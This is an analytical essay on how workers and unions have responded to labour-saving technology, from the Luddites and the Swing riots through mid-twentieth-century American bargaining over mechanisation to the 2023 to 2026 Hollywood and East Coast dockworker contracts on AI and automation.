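### Why the hand-loom weavers fared differently

The croppers and knitters were well placed to organise. Members of each trade did much the same work, so a cut in rates or a new machine threatened most of them at once. They lived in towns and villages where people knew one another, and the croppers had kept trade clubs going despite the laws against them. They also knew which machine they objected to, where it stood and who owned it. The croppers' skills were scarce, and Hobsbawm thinks they were so persistent because they kept much of their control over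 the labour market even after employers had partly mechanised.

Cotton hand-loom weavers had few of these advantages. Around 200,000 of them were scattered across Lancashire and beyond, and a newcomer could learn to weave plain cloth within weeks. Thompson describes trades like theirs, in which people worked at home for merchants, as having too many unorganised workers competing for employment. Many weavers owned their looms, so there was often no employer's machine to break. Their pay also began to fall well before steam looms were common, mainly because so many people had taken up weaving.

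Weavers turned to Parliament for help with wages. In 1807 about 130,000 people signed a petition for a minimum wage, and the Commons rejected a bill for one the following year. In November 1811 clergymen, manufacturers and other residents of Bolton petitioned against wage cuts and high grain prices. A parliamentary committee heard further appeals from cotton workers in 1812, and more wage bills failed in the 1830s. By then many weavers earned about 6 shillings a week, compared with 20 or more at the start of the century.

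The weavers' petition of 1807 shows that large, scattered groups can act together when taking part is easy and safe. But the weavers could not stop newcomers from accepting lower rates. They also broke machines once there were some nearby. In 1826, during another slump, weavers in east Lancashire destroyed around a thousand steam looms in a few days. The comparison with the croppers is imperfect because the trades differed in skill and size as well as in organisation. The knitters were better organised, but their bill also failed in Parliament.

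Hobsbawm observes that employers tended to install machines in good years, when displaced workers could find other jobs and opposition was hard to sustain. By the time bad years returned, other workers were already running the machines. In many trades, the displaced workers could still smash the machines but could no longer bargain over how employers used them. This is a strong reason to doubt that workers can safely wait until the harm from a technology is clear.

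### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers were poor, worked on short contracts and had no craft clubs, yet they produced the largest wave of unrest in English history. It began in Kent in August 1830 and took its name from "Captain Swing", the invented leader whose name appeared on threatening letters. Over the following months there were nearly 3,000 incidents, including arson, robbery, demands for higher wages and attacks on threshing machines.

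Threshing separates grain from its husks. Labourers did this by hand in winter, beating the crop with a hinged stick called a flail, and earned up to half of their winter income from it. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) reports that a horse-powered threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold and a water-powered one about tenfold. In the second half of 1830 alone, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines.

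The economists Caprettini and Voth tested whether threshing machines helped cause the riots. No register of the machines existed, so they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes, mostly for farms with a machine or from manufacturers listing their customers. They added machines mentioned in official farming surveys and compared the results with records of the riots in 9,674 parishes. At least one riot took place in 13.6% of the parishes with no machine on record and in 26.1% of those with one. Combined with their figure for how many parishes had machines, these percentages imply roughly the following numbers.

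| Parishes | Number | Share with a riot | Number with a riot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshing machine on record | about 510 | 26.1% | about 130 |
| No machine on record | about 9,160 | 13.6% | about 1,250 |

Threshing machines doubled the chance of a riot, but about three quarters of the parishes with a machine had no riot. About nine in ten of the parishes that rioted had no machine on record. Some of these did have machines that the newspapers never mentioned, since only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine had appeared in an advertisement. Elsewhere, labourers rioted over wages, tithes or poor relief.

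The doubled risk does not prove that machines caused riots. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would make the effect look too small. Something else about a parish might also have led to both machines and riots. To address these problems, Caprettini and Voth used an instrumental variable, which affects the suspected cause but can affect the outcome only through that cause. Their instrument was the share of a parish's land with heavy, clay-rich soil. Early machines were profitable only for threshing wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on lighter soil. Parishes with heavy soil therefore had fewer machines, for reasons unrelated to how angry their labourers were.

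Other things being equal, a parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than one with no heavy soil. If soil affected riots only through machines, each recorded machine led to 0.218 / 0.034 = 6.4 riots. A simple comparison that ignores soil gives fewer than 0.4 riots per machine.

Much of this difference probably comes from machines missing from the advertisements. If advertisements recorded about one machine in nine everywhere, as they did in the parishes where rioters attacked machines, then each recorded machine represents nine actual ones, and the estimate falls to about 0.7 riots per machine. That is still a large effect, since the average parish had 0.3 riots.

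The method fails if light soil encouraged riots in some way other than through machines. This is possible because wheat districts employed many labourers who had little work in winter. Aidt and Leon-Ablan (2021), in *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest*, found more riots in cereal-growing regions generally. Caprettini and Voth checked that soil type was unrelated to population density, spending on the poor and unrest before 1830, and they allowed for how well each parish suited cereals of any kind. These checks help, although so little unrest was recorded before 1830 that a strong link with soil could hardly have appeared. The study is good evidence that machines contributed to the riots, but the size of the effect is uncertain. It compares parishes, so it cannot show whether the rioters themselves had lost threshing work.

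Other ways of earning a living also seem to have mattered. Caprettini and Voth found that the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearer to 15 manufacturing centres as in the farther half, which fits Hirschman's idea that people protest less when they can leave. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers had once kept a cow or a few sheep. Both results come from simple comparisons without the soil method, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive. Aidt and Leon-Ablan found that enclosure on its own had no relationship with rioting, but riots spread more readily into enclosed parishes. Losing the commons may have left people with fewer ways to support themselves when something else went wrong.

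### How the riots spread

People were more likely to riot after their neighbours had. Aidt, Leon and Satchell (2021), in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, followed 10,335 parishes over 40 weeks and compared each parish with itself from week to week, so soil, poverty and other conditions that hardly changed in that time could not affect the result. The average parish had 0.0054 riots a week, and each riot within 10 kilometres added another 0.0029 the following week, an increase of more than half. At the height of the unrest, one riot led on average to more than one new riot nearby within a week. A threshold model like Granovetter's would predict this kind of sudden growth.

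News of the riots seems to have travelled by word of mouth. Riots became more common in parishes near a fair in the week after it, mainly when riots had already occurred close to the fair. Being near a coach stop or a town with a newspaper made no difference, and most labourers could not read. Arson, threatening letters and other acts that needed only a few people spread about twice as strongly as machine breaking and other large incidents.

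Aidt and colleagues also looked for signs of organisers. Without a list of local activists, they used petitions that parishes had sent to Parliament about slavery, Catholic rights and electoral reform. Riots spread more easily into parishes that had petitioned. Aidt and Leon-Ablan found the same for places with more craftsmen, traders and professionals, but these groups made little difference where no neighbouring parish had rioted. Apparently, local leaders could help unrest spread but not start it. Petitions are only a rough guide to leadership, though, because larger places sent more of them.

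These results cast some doubt on the claim that people must be organised before they can protest. The Swing rioters had no union or national leadership, but they had neighbours in the same position, fairs where they could meet, and perhaps literate shoemakers to lead them.

### Punishment, fewer machines and political reform

The authorities reacted slowly at first. A court gave some of the first machine breakers in Kent only four days in prison, and attacks quickly resumed. A new government took office in November 1830 and had some 2,000 people arrested by December. Courts passed 252 death sentences and commuted most of them, but 19 people were hanged and nearly 500 were transported to Australia. Aidt and colleagues found that arrests reduced later rioting in the same parish but did not stop riots from spreading to neighbouring parishes.

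The labourers soon lost the wage rises they had won, but threshing machines did not return on anything like their former scale. Hobsbawm judged the Swing riots perhaps the most effective machine breaking of all, though he could not say how much the rioters had contributed to this outcome, because many farmers had never been keen on the machines. Some farmers left their machines in the open for the crowd to destroy. Magistrates in several places advised farmers to stop using the machines, until the Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, rebuked the magistrates. Some parishes may therefore have had no riot because the farmers gave in first, and counting riots misses such successes.

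The riots may also have helped change the electoral system. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, studied the general election of 1831, which was in effect a referendum on a bill to extend the vote. They counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the 1831 results with those of 1830. Pro-reform parties gained more seats where more riots had occurred nearby. On the most cautious estimate, the riots explain about half of the national swing to those parties. Riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which was held before most of the riots took place, so it is less likely that these areas had favoured reform all along.

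*What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), a later paper by the same two economists, examined the Commons vote of March 1831, before the election, when members approved the bill by 302 votes to 301. It found that unrest in towns had some influence on how members voted, but rural unrest did not. This differs from the earlier finding but is compatible with it, since the Swing riots could have frightened local voters into choosing new members without changing the minds of the old ones.

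The Reform Act of June 1832 roughly doubled the electorate, from 2 or 3% of the English population to between 4 and 6%. It gave the vote to householders and tenants with enough property, but farm labourers did not qualify.

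## How unions bargained over mechanisation from the 1920s to the 1970s

By the middle of the twentieth century, many American workers had a legal union to bargain for them, which the Luddites and the Swing rioters had lacked. From 1935, federal law required most private employers to negotiate with a union if a majority of their workers had chosen it.

In *Union Policies and Industrial Management* (1941), the economist Sumner Slichter sorted unions' responses to new machines into obstruction, competition and control. A larger 1960 study, which he wrote with two colleagues, added other responses, including willing acceptance.

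Some unions obstructed mechanisation by trying to keep machines out. Joseph Weber, president of the American Federation of Musicians, wrote in International Musician's *President's Report to Boston Convention* (1930) that American cigar makers had done this and that their union had almost collapsed. Other unions tried to compete with machines by making the old method cheaper. Early in the twentieth century, glass-bottle blowers accepted large cuts in their piece rates but still lost most of their work to automatic machines.

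A union that seeks control accepts the machine on condition that its own members run it. The economist George Barnett writes in *Machinery and Labor* (1926) that in 1887 printers still set type by hand much as they had in the sixteenth century. Newspapers then bought linotypes, keyboard machines that cast a whole line of type in metal. The International Typographical Union had its members learn to use them and insisted that employers hire these members at union rates. Barnett judged the outcome a success.

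Rubber workers accepted the automatic presses that tyre factories installed in the early 1960s, even though the presses let one employee do the work of a dozen or more. Killingsworth (1962), in *Industrial Relations and Automation*, knew of no case in which the union had seriously challenged the job cuts. He thought this was because jobs in such factories had always changed with the seasons and with orders. Most of the jobs took only hours or days to learn, and long-serving workers had the right to transfer to others in the plant.

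Unions seem to have responded to mechanisation most often by accepting it. In a 1979 study of American unions and innovation, Doris McLaughlin classed almost half of their responses as willing acceptance, about a quarter as opposition, and another quarter as adjustment, in which the union accepts the machine and bargains over its effects. Opposition usually gave way to acceptance or adjustment.

### When a union gains from a machine

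In *Union Attitudes to Labor-Saving Innovation*, the economists Dowrick and Spencer (1994) model when a union that cares about both wages and jobs should want a labour-saving machine. If wages stay fixed, the answer depends on how much sales grow. The machine lowers the labour cost of each unit, so the firm can cut its price and sell more. Members gain jobs if sales grow by more than output per worker, and lose jobs if sales grow by less.

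Suppose ten firms make the same product, and a machine lets each worker make 25% more of it. If only one firm installs the machine, it can undercut the other nine. If its sales then rise by 40%, it needs 12% more workers (1.40 / 1.25 = 1.12). If all ten install it, none can take customers from the others, and each firm's sales might rise by only 10%. Each then needs 12% fewer workers (1.10 / 1.25 = 0.88).

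A union that represents workers at one of these firms would welcome the machine if it expected the other nine to keep their old equipment, while a union for the whole industry would oppose it. If each firm has its own union, and each union hopes to win work from the other firms, all ten may accept the machine and lose members. This resembles Olson's problem, with unions in place of individual workers.

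Dowrick and Spencer expect craft unions, whose members all do the same kind of work, to be more hostile to machines than a union for everyone at the firm. Bargaining over pay can reduce this hostility, because a union that cares mostly about wages may gain from a machine by claiming part of the savings, even if some jobs disappear. A union that cares mostly about jobs may still lose. In the model, a union's attitude depends on how much its members fear losing their jobs, and its strength has no systematic effect. Unemployment insurance should therefore make unions more willing to accept machines.

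The model leaves out working conditions and control over the pace of work, which mattered a great deal to many workers. It also assumes that unions and employers settle wages only after the machine arrives, because neither side can commit beforehand. But some American unions did agree terms in advance, and the best-known agreement covered the West Coast docks.

### The West Coast longshore agreement of 1960

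Longshoremen load and unload ships. In the 1950s they still moved most cargo by hand, piece by piece, using slings and winches to lift it in and out of the hold. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), had won much control over the work through strikes in the 1930s. *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a critical local history by Carlsson, describes a limit of 2,100 pounds on each sling load and many eight-man crews in which four men worked while the other four drank coffee and played cards.

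By the late 1950s, shipping companies were demanding lower costs, and the union's president, Harry Bridges, no longer believed the union could hold off machinery indefinitely. A union investigation in 1957 concluded that members could get good terms in return for accepting machines, and the two sides then negotiated for about two years. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) sets out the employers' side of the bargain.

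Employers won the right to change methods, use labour-saving machines and stop hiring men they did not need. The old limit on sling loads now applied only to loads that longshoremen built under the same conditions as before. When cargo arrived on pallets, employers no longer had to have longshoremen handle it again on the dock. The minimum gang for general cargo became eight men, plus a gang boss in some ports. Employers had to add two men to unload cargo by hand, or four to load it, but they could send the extra men away when machines did the lifting.

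The agreement also banned "speed-up", but it defined this as an onerous workload for the individual, so higher output from machines or smaller crews did not count. If the two sides could not agree how many men a new method needed, the employer's figure applied until the grievance procedure settled it. Men had to keep working during disputes unless they had a genuine concern about health or safety. If they stopped in breach of the agreement, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day from the fund they had promised.

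That fund came to $29 million, made up of $5 million a year for five and a half years and $1.5 million that employers had already set aside. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Improving Productivity* (1971) lists what it offered:

| Benefit | Terms in the 1960 agreement |
|---|---|
| Retirement | $7,920, either at once or as $220 a month for three years, on top of the normal pension |
| Compulsory early retirement, if work ran short | $320 a month until age 65 |
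| Guaranteed weekly pay | Payable if mechanisation cut the working week below 35 hours |
| Death or disability | Up to $5,000 or $7,920 |

The pay guarantee did not apply if hours fell because trade was slack. It covered only A men, who were already fully registered in 1960. B men, who took the work that A men left, got no guarantee, and neither did casual labourers or anyone who joined the industry later.

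More than a third of the members who voted opposed the deal. Some younger men called it an "old man's contract" because it offered generous pensions but little they could expect to use soon. The writer Eric Hoffer, who worked on the San Francisco docks, said his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" conditions that earlier longshoremen had won. As sling loads grew, men wrote complaints on warehouse walls about "Bridges loads". According to Carlsson, the shipping industry saved about $200 million from 1960 to 1966, almost seven times what it paid into the fund.

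Still, nobody lost a steady job to machinery in those years. Trade boomed, partly because of the Vietnam War, so the fund never had to make up anyone's weekly pay. In 1966 the union agreed to drop the guarantee, and each eligible man received $1,223 from the money that had built up. A new five-year agreement raised the retirement payment to $13,000.

The union's leaders later admitted that they had underestimated how fast shipping containers would spread. Workers could pack containers miles inland, and many who did belonged to a rival union, the Teamsters. West Coast longshoremen worked 17% fewer hours in 1970 than in 1960. By the start of 1971, membership had fallen by 15%, from 14,490 to 12,277.

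In July 1971 about 15,000 Pacific longshoremen went on strike, mainly over containers and guaranteed work. *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975*, a chronology by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1974), records that the strike closed the ports for 134 days in all, interrupted when a court ordered the men back to work. They won a guaranteed 36 hours' pay a week for A men and 18 for B men. Employers also agreed to pay a tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed near the ports, but a federal judge ruled the tax illegal within months.

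The longshoremen gave up a pay guarantee in 1966, when it looked unnecessary, and went on strike for one in 1971. Carlsson blames the 1960 agreement for thousands of lost jobs and for the decline of San Francisco's port, though he allows that the union may have had no choice. The port also had too little room for containers, which the union could not have changed. A better criticism is that the agreement based its payments on the machines people could see in 1960 and left the union poorly prepared for later ones.

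### New York's newspaper typesetters, 1948 to 1974

The New York branch of the International Typographical Union, known as Big Six, held out much longer. Parker (2022), in *Adapt or Resist?*, traces its campaign through newspaper reports and the union's own votes. The typesetters faced two new technologies. Teletypesetting used punched paper tape to run typesetting machines automatically, and news agencies could sell newspapers the tape ready-made. Phototypesetting replaced metal type with photographic images of the text.

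From 1948, contracts barred New York's daily newspapers from using methods such as teletypesetting unless the printers' union, known as Big Six, went on strike. By the early 1950s, American newspapers used about 3,000 teletypesetting units, but New York's dailies used none. In 1955 the publishers agreed that any such work would belong to the union. The union then made the equipment expensive to use. Under rules agreed in 1961, a newspaper had to train twice as many operators as it needed, in a 70-week course that cost $2,000 a person, while paying them full wages. Each union member could oversee at most three automatic machines.

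In December 1962 Big Six went on strike, partly over the use of tape from news agencies. New York had no daily newspapers for 114 days. Three years later the union won a veto over new automated equipment, along with all the direct savings from outside tape, which went into a union fund. It enforced its demands with "chapel meetings", which stopped typesetting while they lasted. In May 1970, the meetings took up 17 hours of each day at The New York Times.

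Not every newspaper could afford this. The Long Island Star-Journal argued that it would go out of business unless it could automate. The union refused and went on strike in March 1968, and the paper closed for good.

Big Six lost its power to block automation in 1974, when the Daily News used phototypesetting machines and staff from outside the union to print during a slowdown. The union's president, Bertram Powers, smashed one of the new printing plates, and police arrested him. The typesetters walked out, but members of the other newspaper unions crossed their picket line and the paper kept appearing. Big Six settled after 16 days. It let publishers automate as they liked, and in return every regular typesetter and substitute got a job for life, or up to $15,000 to retire early.

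The votes show what members wanted from their leaders.

| Year | What Big Six members voted on | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Contract setting terms for some automation | 40% |
| 1961 | The same terms, after members elected new negotiators | 51.7% |
| 1962 | Permission to strike | 97.7% |
| 1963 | Contract to end the strike, allowing some outside tape | 49% |
| 1963 | The same contract, second vote | 59.2% |
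| 1965 | Contract with a veto over automation | 94% |
| 1970 | Contract keeping the veto | 97.3% |
| 1974 | Unlimited automation in return for jobs for life | 96.1% |

The near-unanimous results probably exaggerate how united the members were, since only 301 people voted in 1970, compared with 7,346 in the second vote of 1961. Even so, the members' main objection was to unemployment. They had fought modest amounts of automation for a quarter of a century, but accepted any amount of it once their own jobs were safe.

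After the bargain, publishers had no reason to hire new typesetters, so the union's membership could only shrink, and the national union disbanded in 1986. Railway unions had won similar protection on a larger scale. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes a 1965 agreement for nearly 300,000 railway workers that let companies cut jobs only as people left, and by no more than 6% a year, except when business fell sharply. Terms like these take away current members' reason to fight. The loss falls on people who would have entered the trade later, and they have no vote in the union.

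### Musicians and recorded sound

Until the late 1920s, accompanying silent films in cinemas was the largest source of steady work for professional musicians. Films with synchronised sound made these musicians unnecessary. Weber reported in *International Musician*, the union's magazine, that the number of theatre musicians fell from 19,250 in 1928–29 to 13,860 a year later. About 22,000 of these jobs eventually disappeared, and recording film soundtracks provided only a few hundred new ones, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *American Federation of Musicians*.

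Weber told the union's 1930 convention that he would support a strike that could succeed, but that this one would demand useless sacrifices. His view was reasonable, because a cinema with a sound film did not need an orchestra and would have saved money if the players walked out. He was also unwilling to oppose technology as such. In its own history, the American Federation of Musicians quotes his warning that nothing would destroy an organisation's usefulness more surely than "to set its face against progress".

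The union appealed to the public instead. In 1930 it set up the Music Defense League, which spent more than $500,000 on newspaper advertisements in the United States and Canada. The advertisements depicted recorded music as a maniacal robot, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*, and urged readers to demand live musicians in theatres. But a sympathetic reader could do little except stay away from sound films, which most people enjoyed.

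Not all musicians fully supported the campaign, either. *Canned Music* (1930), a report in New Zealand's Poverty Bay Herald, described those who earned £2 an hour recording in Hollywood as lukewarm.

James Petrillo, who led the union's Chicago branch and became national president in 1940, tried to stop musicians from making recordings. By then the main threat came from records, which radio stations and jukebox companies played without paying the musicians. In 1937 barely a tenth of the country's 600 commercial radio stations employed any musicians, according to Wald's *Timeline of Labor Issues in the U.S. Music Industry*. That year Petrillo forbade members in Chicago to make records without permission. The ban cost them about $150,000 in wages, and several record companies left the city.

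A national recording ban was harder to escape because the union had organised nearly all professional players in bands and orchestras. Petrillo imposed one in August 1942, while the United States was at war. A government official, writing for the armed services and several departments, urged him to back down as a patriotic duty, according to part of a letter reproduced by the broadcasters' trade association NAB (1943). Petrillo offered only to let members record for the armed forces. NAB reports that he told senators the ban was a strike "against the machine" and argued that professional musicians would have no livelihood within two years if they kept making records.

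The record companies held out at first because they had stockpiled music and could reissue old recordings. Decca settled in September 1943, and the two largest companies, RCA Victor and Columbia, in November 1944. They agreed to pay a royalty on each record into a union fund, which hired musicians to give free public concerts. The fund spent about $4.5 million between 1947 and 1949. A 1947 law, the Taft-Hartley Act, forced the companies to stop paying the union directly. Petrillo banned recording again for most of 1948, until the companies agreed to pay into an independent fund.

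The musicians thus won little in 1930, when they sought public sympathy, and much more in 1942, when they defied the government in wartime. The main difference was that record companies needed musicians to make new records, while cinemas no longer needed them to show films. The comparison is imperfect because the economy was collapsing in 1930 and booming in 1942, when companies had more money to share. But Petrillo's failure in Chicago also suggests that the power to stop production mattered most, since he had the same complaint there but could not stop companies from recording elsewhere.

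The fund did not restore the lost jobs. By the late 1960s it was paying for more than 30,000 concerts a year and hiring musicians over 300,000 times, but its budget of about $7 million allowed less than $25 per hiring. The fund also divided the union's members, because the musicians who made the records had given up work during the bans, yet the royalties went to other players. Some on the West Coast left the union in protest, and in 1964 the union agreed that half of the money should go to recording musicians.

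### Why craft unions resisted and industrial unions adapted

Parker argues that a union's response depends mainly on how many different occupations it represents. He contrasts craft unions with industrial unions, which represent everyone in an industry or workplace, whatever their job. If a machine would replace 20 of a plant's 100 workers, the other 80 may gain from it, because a more profitable employer can pay more and is less likely to close. A strike against the machine would cost them wages and bring them little.

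Suppose a machine threatens the jobs of 20 workers out of 100. If one industrial union represents all 100, its leaders have good reason to give way. If they fight and lose, the 20 lose their jobs anyway, and the leaders must answer to the 80 who never wanted a fight. If they accept the machine, the members with the most reason to vote them out leave. But if the 20 have their own craft union, everyone in it faces the same threat, and its leaders have to resist.

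Parker tested this on Big Six and, for the years 1954 to 1969, on the AFL-CIO federation, particularly its industrial unions. He read the federation's archives, including a library file of 182 documents on automation. In 1956 the federation's president, George Meany, wrote that "labor welcomes these technological changes". The industrial unions asked for advance notice, retraining, severance pay and early retirement, and later for new federal programmes that would have relieved employers of most of the expense. They knew that automation would hurt older and less skilled members, but they expected it to bring the rest better pay and less tedious work.

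These cases fit the theory, but two cases are too few to rule out other explanations. Parker acknowledges that industrial unions also tend to be larger and to have less skilled members, which could account for the difference. He found no direct evidence that ordinary members pressed the leaders of the industrial unions to accept automation. It is also awkward to compare a local union with a national federation that included the typographers' national union, since welcoming automation in a pamphlet is easier than agreeing to it in a particular plant.

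Other evidence suggests that the kind of job matters as well as the kind of union. Killingsworth noticed that skilled maintenance workers guarded the boundaries of their jobs even when they belonged to an industrial union. They had spent years learning a trade and could seldom move to another job with similar pay and status. At one Ford plant, the United Auto Workers, an industrial union, refused to accept a job the company wanted to create by combining parts of seven skilled trades. But Killingsworth thought such disputes were harder to settle where each trade had its own union and could strike alone. In 1961, for example, the flight engineers' union shut down most major American airlines because pilots wanted the third seat in the cockpit of the new jets.

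The West Coast longshoremen fit the theory less well. Most of them did similar work, so by Parker's argument they should have resisted mechanisation. They did for more than twenty years, but then gave up their work rules in exchange for pensions and a pay guarantee. The typesetters made a similar exchange in 1974. A union's structure may therefore be a better guide to how much it demands for accepting a machine than to whether it accepts one.

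### Electrification and strikes in Sweden

These unions were all trying to protect work that machines threatened, but a new technology can also lead workers who benefit from it to strike. *More Power to the People* (2021), by the economic historians Jakob Molinder, Tobias Karlsson and Kerstin Enflo, examines strikes as the electricity grid spread across Sweden between 1900 and 1920. It compares strikes in almost 2,500 parishes, before and after each got electricity, with strikes in parishes that did not yet have it.

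Strikes increased where electricity arrived, but factory owners might have been keener to buy electric motors where workers were already becoming restless. Molinder and colleagues therefore also used each parish's distance from the large hydroelectric plants as an instrumental variable, much as Caprettini and Voth used heavy soil, and found the same result.

Electric machinery did replace some workers, but most of the additional strikes took place in industries where employment was growing. Strikers were also more likely to demand better terms than to resist cuts. Molinder and colleagues conclude that electricity led to strikes because it gave workers more bargaining power, not because displaced workers rebelled.

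This is good evidence about strikes but weaker evidence about how displaced workers felt, because someone who has lost a job has no employer to strike against and may have left the parish. The method would also mislead if places near the power plants were becoming more prone to strikes for some other reason, such as new industries moving in. Still, the Swing rioters were losing their winter work, whereas Swedish factories with electric power were hiring, and their workers used ordinary union methods to ask for more. An increase in strikes after a new technology arrives therefore does not reliably show that the technology is destroying jobs.

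### The automation alarm of the early 1960s

Americans worried about automation long before AI. The word "automation" became about 68 times more common in American books between 1950 and 1964, according to Parker. In October 1955 a congressional committee held nine days of hearings on automation, and no witness, from unions or management, opposed it. President Kennedy set up an advisory committee within weeks of taking office in 1961. By 1964 the AFL-CIO's weekly newspaper mentioned automation on almost one page in three.

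People used the word "automation" so loosely that Killingsworth complained it had become a synonym for anything that might cost someone a job. In 1959, for example, the meat-packing company Armour and two unions agreed to create a $500,000 "Automation Fund". Armour had just closed six plants and dismissed about 5,000 people, but it did so because the plants were obsolete and it had too many of them. Meat packing had hardly any automation at the time.

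The alarm had some basis, since unemployment averaged 6.7% in 1961. Some economists blamed machines for eliminating jobs faster than workers could retrain, while others blamed too little spending by people and businesses. In August 1964 President Johnson signed a bill creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to study the question.

In its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, the commission accepted that machines displaced particular workers, sometimes with severe effects, but blamed the high unemployment of recent years mainly on slow economic growth. The report's best-known phrase is that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". The commission wanted the government to keep demand high, employ people who could not find other work, and guarantee families a minimum income.

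By then the unemployment that had prompted the inquiry was falling. It averaged 3.8% in 1966, after a large tax cut in 1964 and a rapid increase in spending on the Vietnam War. Employers were short of workers, which made it hard to persuade people that machines were causing mass unemployment. The war, inflation and conflict over civil rights also competed for attention and may have helped the issue fade. But companies kept buying machines while unemployment fell, which supports the commission's view that automation had not been the main cause of the earlier unemployment.

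Workers whose own trade was shrinking took little comfort from a low national unemployment rate. The typesetters were stopping work for 17 hours a day in 1970, and the longshoremen began their 134-day strike in 1971, when automation was no longer a leading national issue. They could act without the public sharing their worry because each group already had a union, a contract to renegotiate and an employer that still needed them.

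## Union agreements on AI, 2023 to 2026

Hollywood's writers and actors were among the first workers to strike over generative AI. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck for 148 days and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, for 118. Both unions also wanted better pay, and they won rules on AI in their contracts. Those contracts ran out in 2026, when the technology could do far more, so the unions had to decide how much stronger the rules they sought should be.

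### Film and television writers

The 2023 writers' contract lets studios generate scripts with AI but takes away much of the saving. Otherwise, a studio could have AI produce a screenplay and then pay a writer the lower fee for a rewrite. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, the WGA's guide for members, the studio must treat that writer as the first to work on the script. Studios must also tell writers when material they hand over came from AI. They can't require a writer to use AI, and a writer who wants to use it needs the studio's consent.

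These rules don't stop a studio from hiring fewer writers and expecting more from each, but separate staffing rules limit this. Some series must employ two writers during production besides the showrunner, who leads the writing. The 2026 contract extends this requirement to more pay-television and streaming series.

The new contract adds little on AI. According to the WGA's summary, the contract keeps the 2023 AI rules until May 2030 and requires a company that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system to tell the guild in writing. The guild can ask to discuss the terms, including payment for writers, but the company does not have to pay them. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI.

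In 2026, three years after a strike that was partly about AI, the guild put members' health insurance first. Its health fund was under strain because the industry had cut jobs and medical bills had risen, and the guild won $280 million in new contributions from the companies.

Arbitrators hear claims that a studio has broken the contract. Detecting a breach may be harder than punishing it, since a writer can't always tell when a studio has used AI without disclosing it.

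### Actors

In 2023 SAG-AFTRA won performers the right to consent to and be paid for digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a particular performer. Actors also faced competition from "synthetics", AI-generated characters that look human but resemble no identifiable person. A studio that wanted to use one only had to notify the union and bargain. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes the changes since then.

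| Use of AI | Earlier rule | Rule in the 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A synthetic in a role that a human would otherwise play | Notice and bargaining | Also has to bring "significant additional value" to the film |
| A replica that the studio did not make itself | Consent, with pay open to negotiation | At least a day's minimum pay, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where an actor would get them |
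| A replica that dubs a performance into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Digital changes that stay within what was "scripted" | No further consent needed | Only a script the performer had received by the time they last performed the scene counts |

A studio that wants to use a synthetic performer may therefore have to show an arbitrator what the performer adds to the film, and saving money would probably not be enough. The union can seek damages above what an actor would have earned. Otherwise, breaking the rule would cost a studio no more than hiring an actor.

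The rule is still far from a ban, because "significant" is vague and a digital replica can count as human performance for this purpose. A studio could hire a few actors, make digital replicas of them with their consent and employ fewer people overall.

The agreement also protects the union's ability to strike. If a studio needs a performer's consent to use their replica, it can't use the replica during a strike in which the performer could refuse to work. Otherwise studios might use replicas to keep releasing material while strikers lost pay, as record companies did with stockpiled recordings in 1942. After a strike that lasted almost eleven months in 2024 and 2025, video game performers won a similar right to suspend their consent during a strike.

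SAG-AFTRA got its 2026 terms without a strike. It began talks in February and reached a deal on 2 May, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*, and Screen Daily reports that 91.4% of the votes were in favour. The studios had good reason to avoid another stoppage like the one in 2023. The actors' notice rule on AI training is also almost the same as the writers', which suggests that a clause can spread easily between unions that bargain with the same employers.

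### Dockworkers on the East Coast

In October 2024 about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) went on strike at ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. After three days they suspended the strike in return for a 62% raise over six years, which would take the top hourly wage from $39 to $63. The raise depended on a deal over automation by 15 January, and the two sides reached one a week early, according to Fortune's *dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025). Nearly 99% of the members who voted approved the contract, according to the ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen's Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025).

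The contract, published by the employers' group USMX, goes further than the Hollywood agreements by banning some automation outright. Until September 2030, ports can't build fully automated terminals or use fully automated equipment to handle containers. The contract defines "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction", so a machine can still do most of the work if a human operates it. Ports also can't operate ship-to-shore cranes remotely, or use automation or AI for the work of clerks, who record and direct the movement of containers.

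Before buying other new technology, an employer must notify the union, and local negotiators then have 120 days to agree on staffing and training. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute. If the committee also fails, the dispute must go to an arbitrator within another 30 days. The arbitrator must issue a binding decision within 30 days after the hearing. The union can therefore delay the technology for about seven months, plus the time needed for the hearing, but it can't veto technology that the contract allows.

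The ILA contract for East and Gulf coast ports allows limited automation, such as remotely operated cranes that stack containers in the yard. FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* describes this automation as linked to job guarantees. The contract requires at least one operator per crane while ships and trucks are both being served, and leaves staffing for ship work alone to local talks. It also continues a form of compensation dating from 1960, in which employers pay royalties on containers that ILA members did not pack or unpack. Four of these royalties total $4.50 a ton and pay for extra wages and health care.

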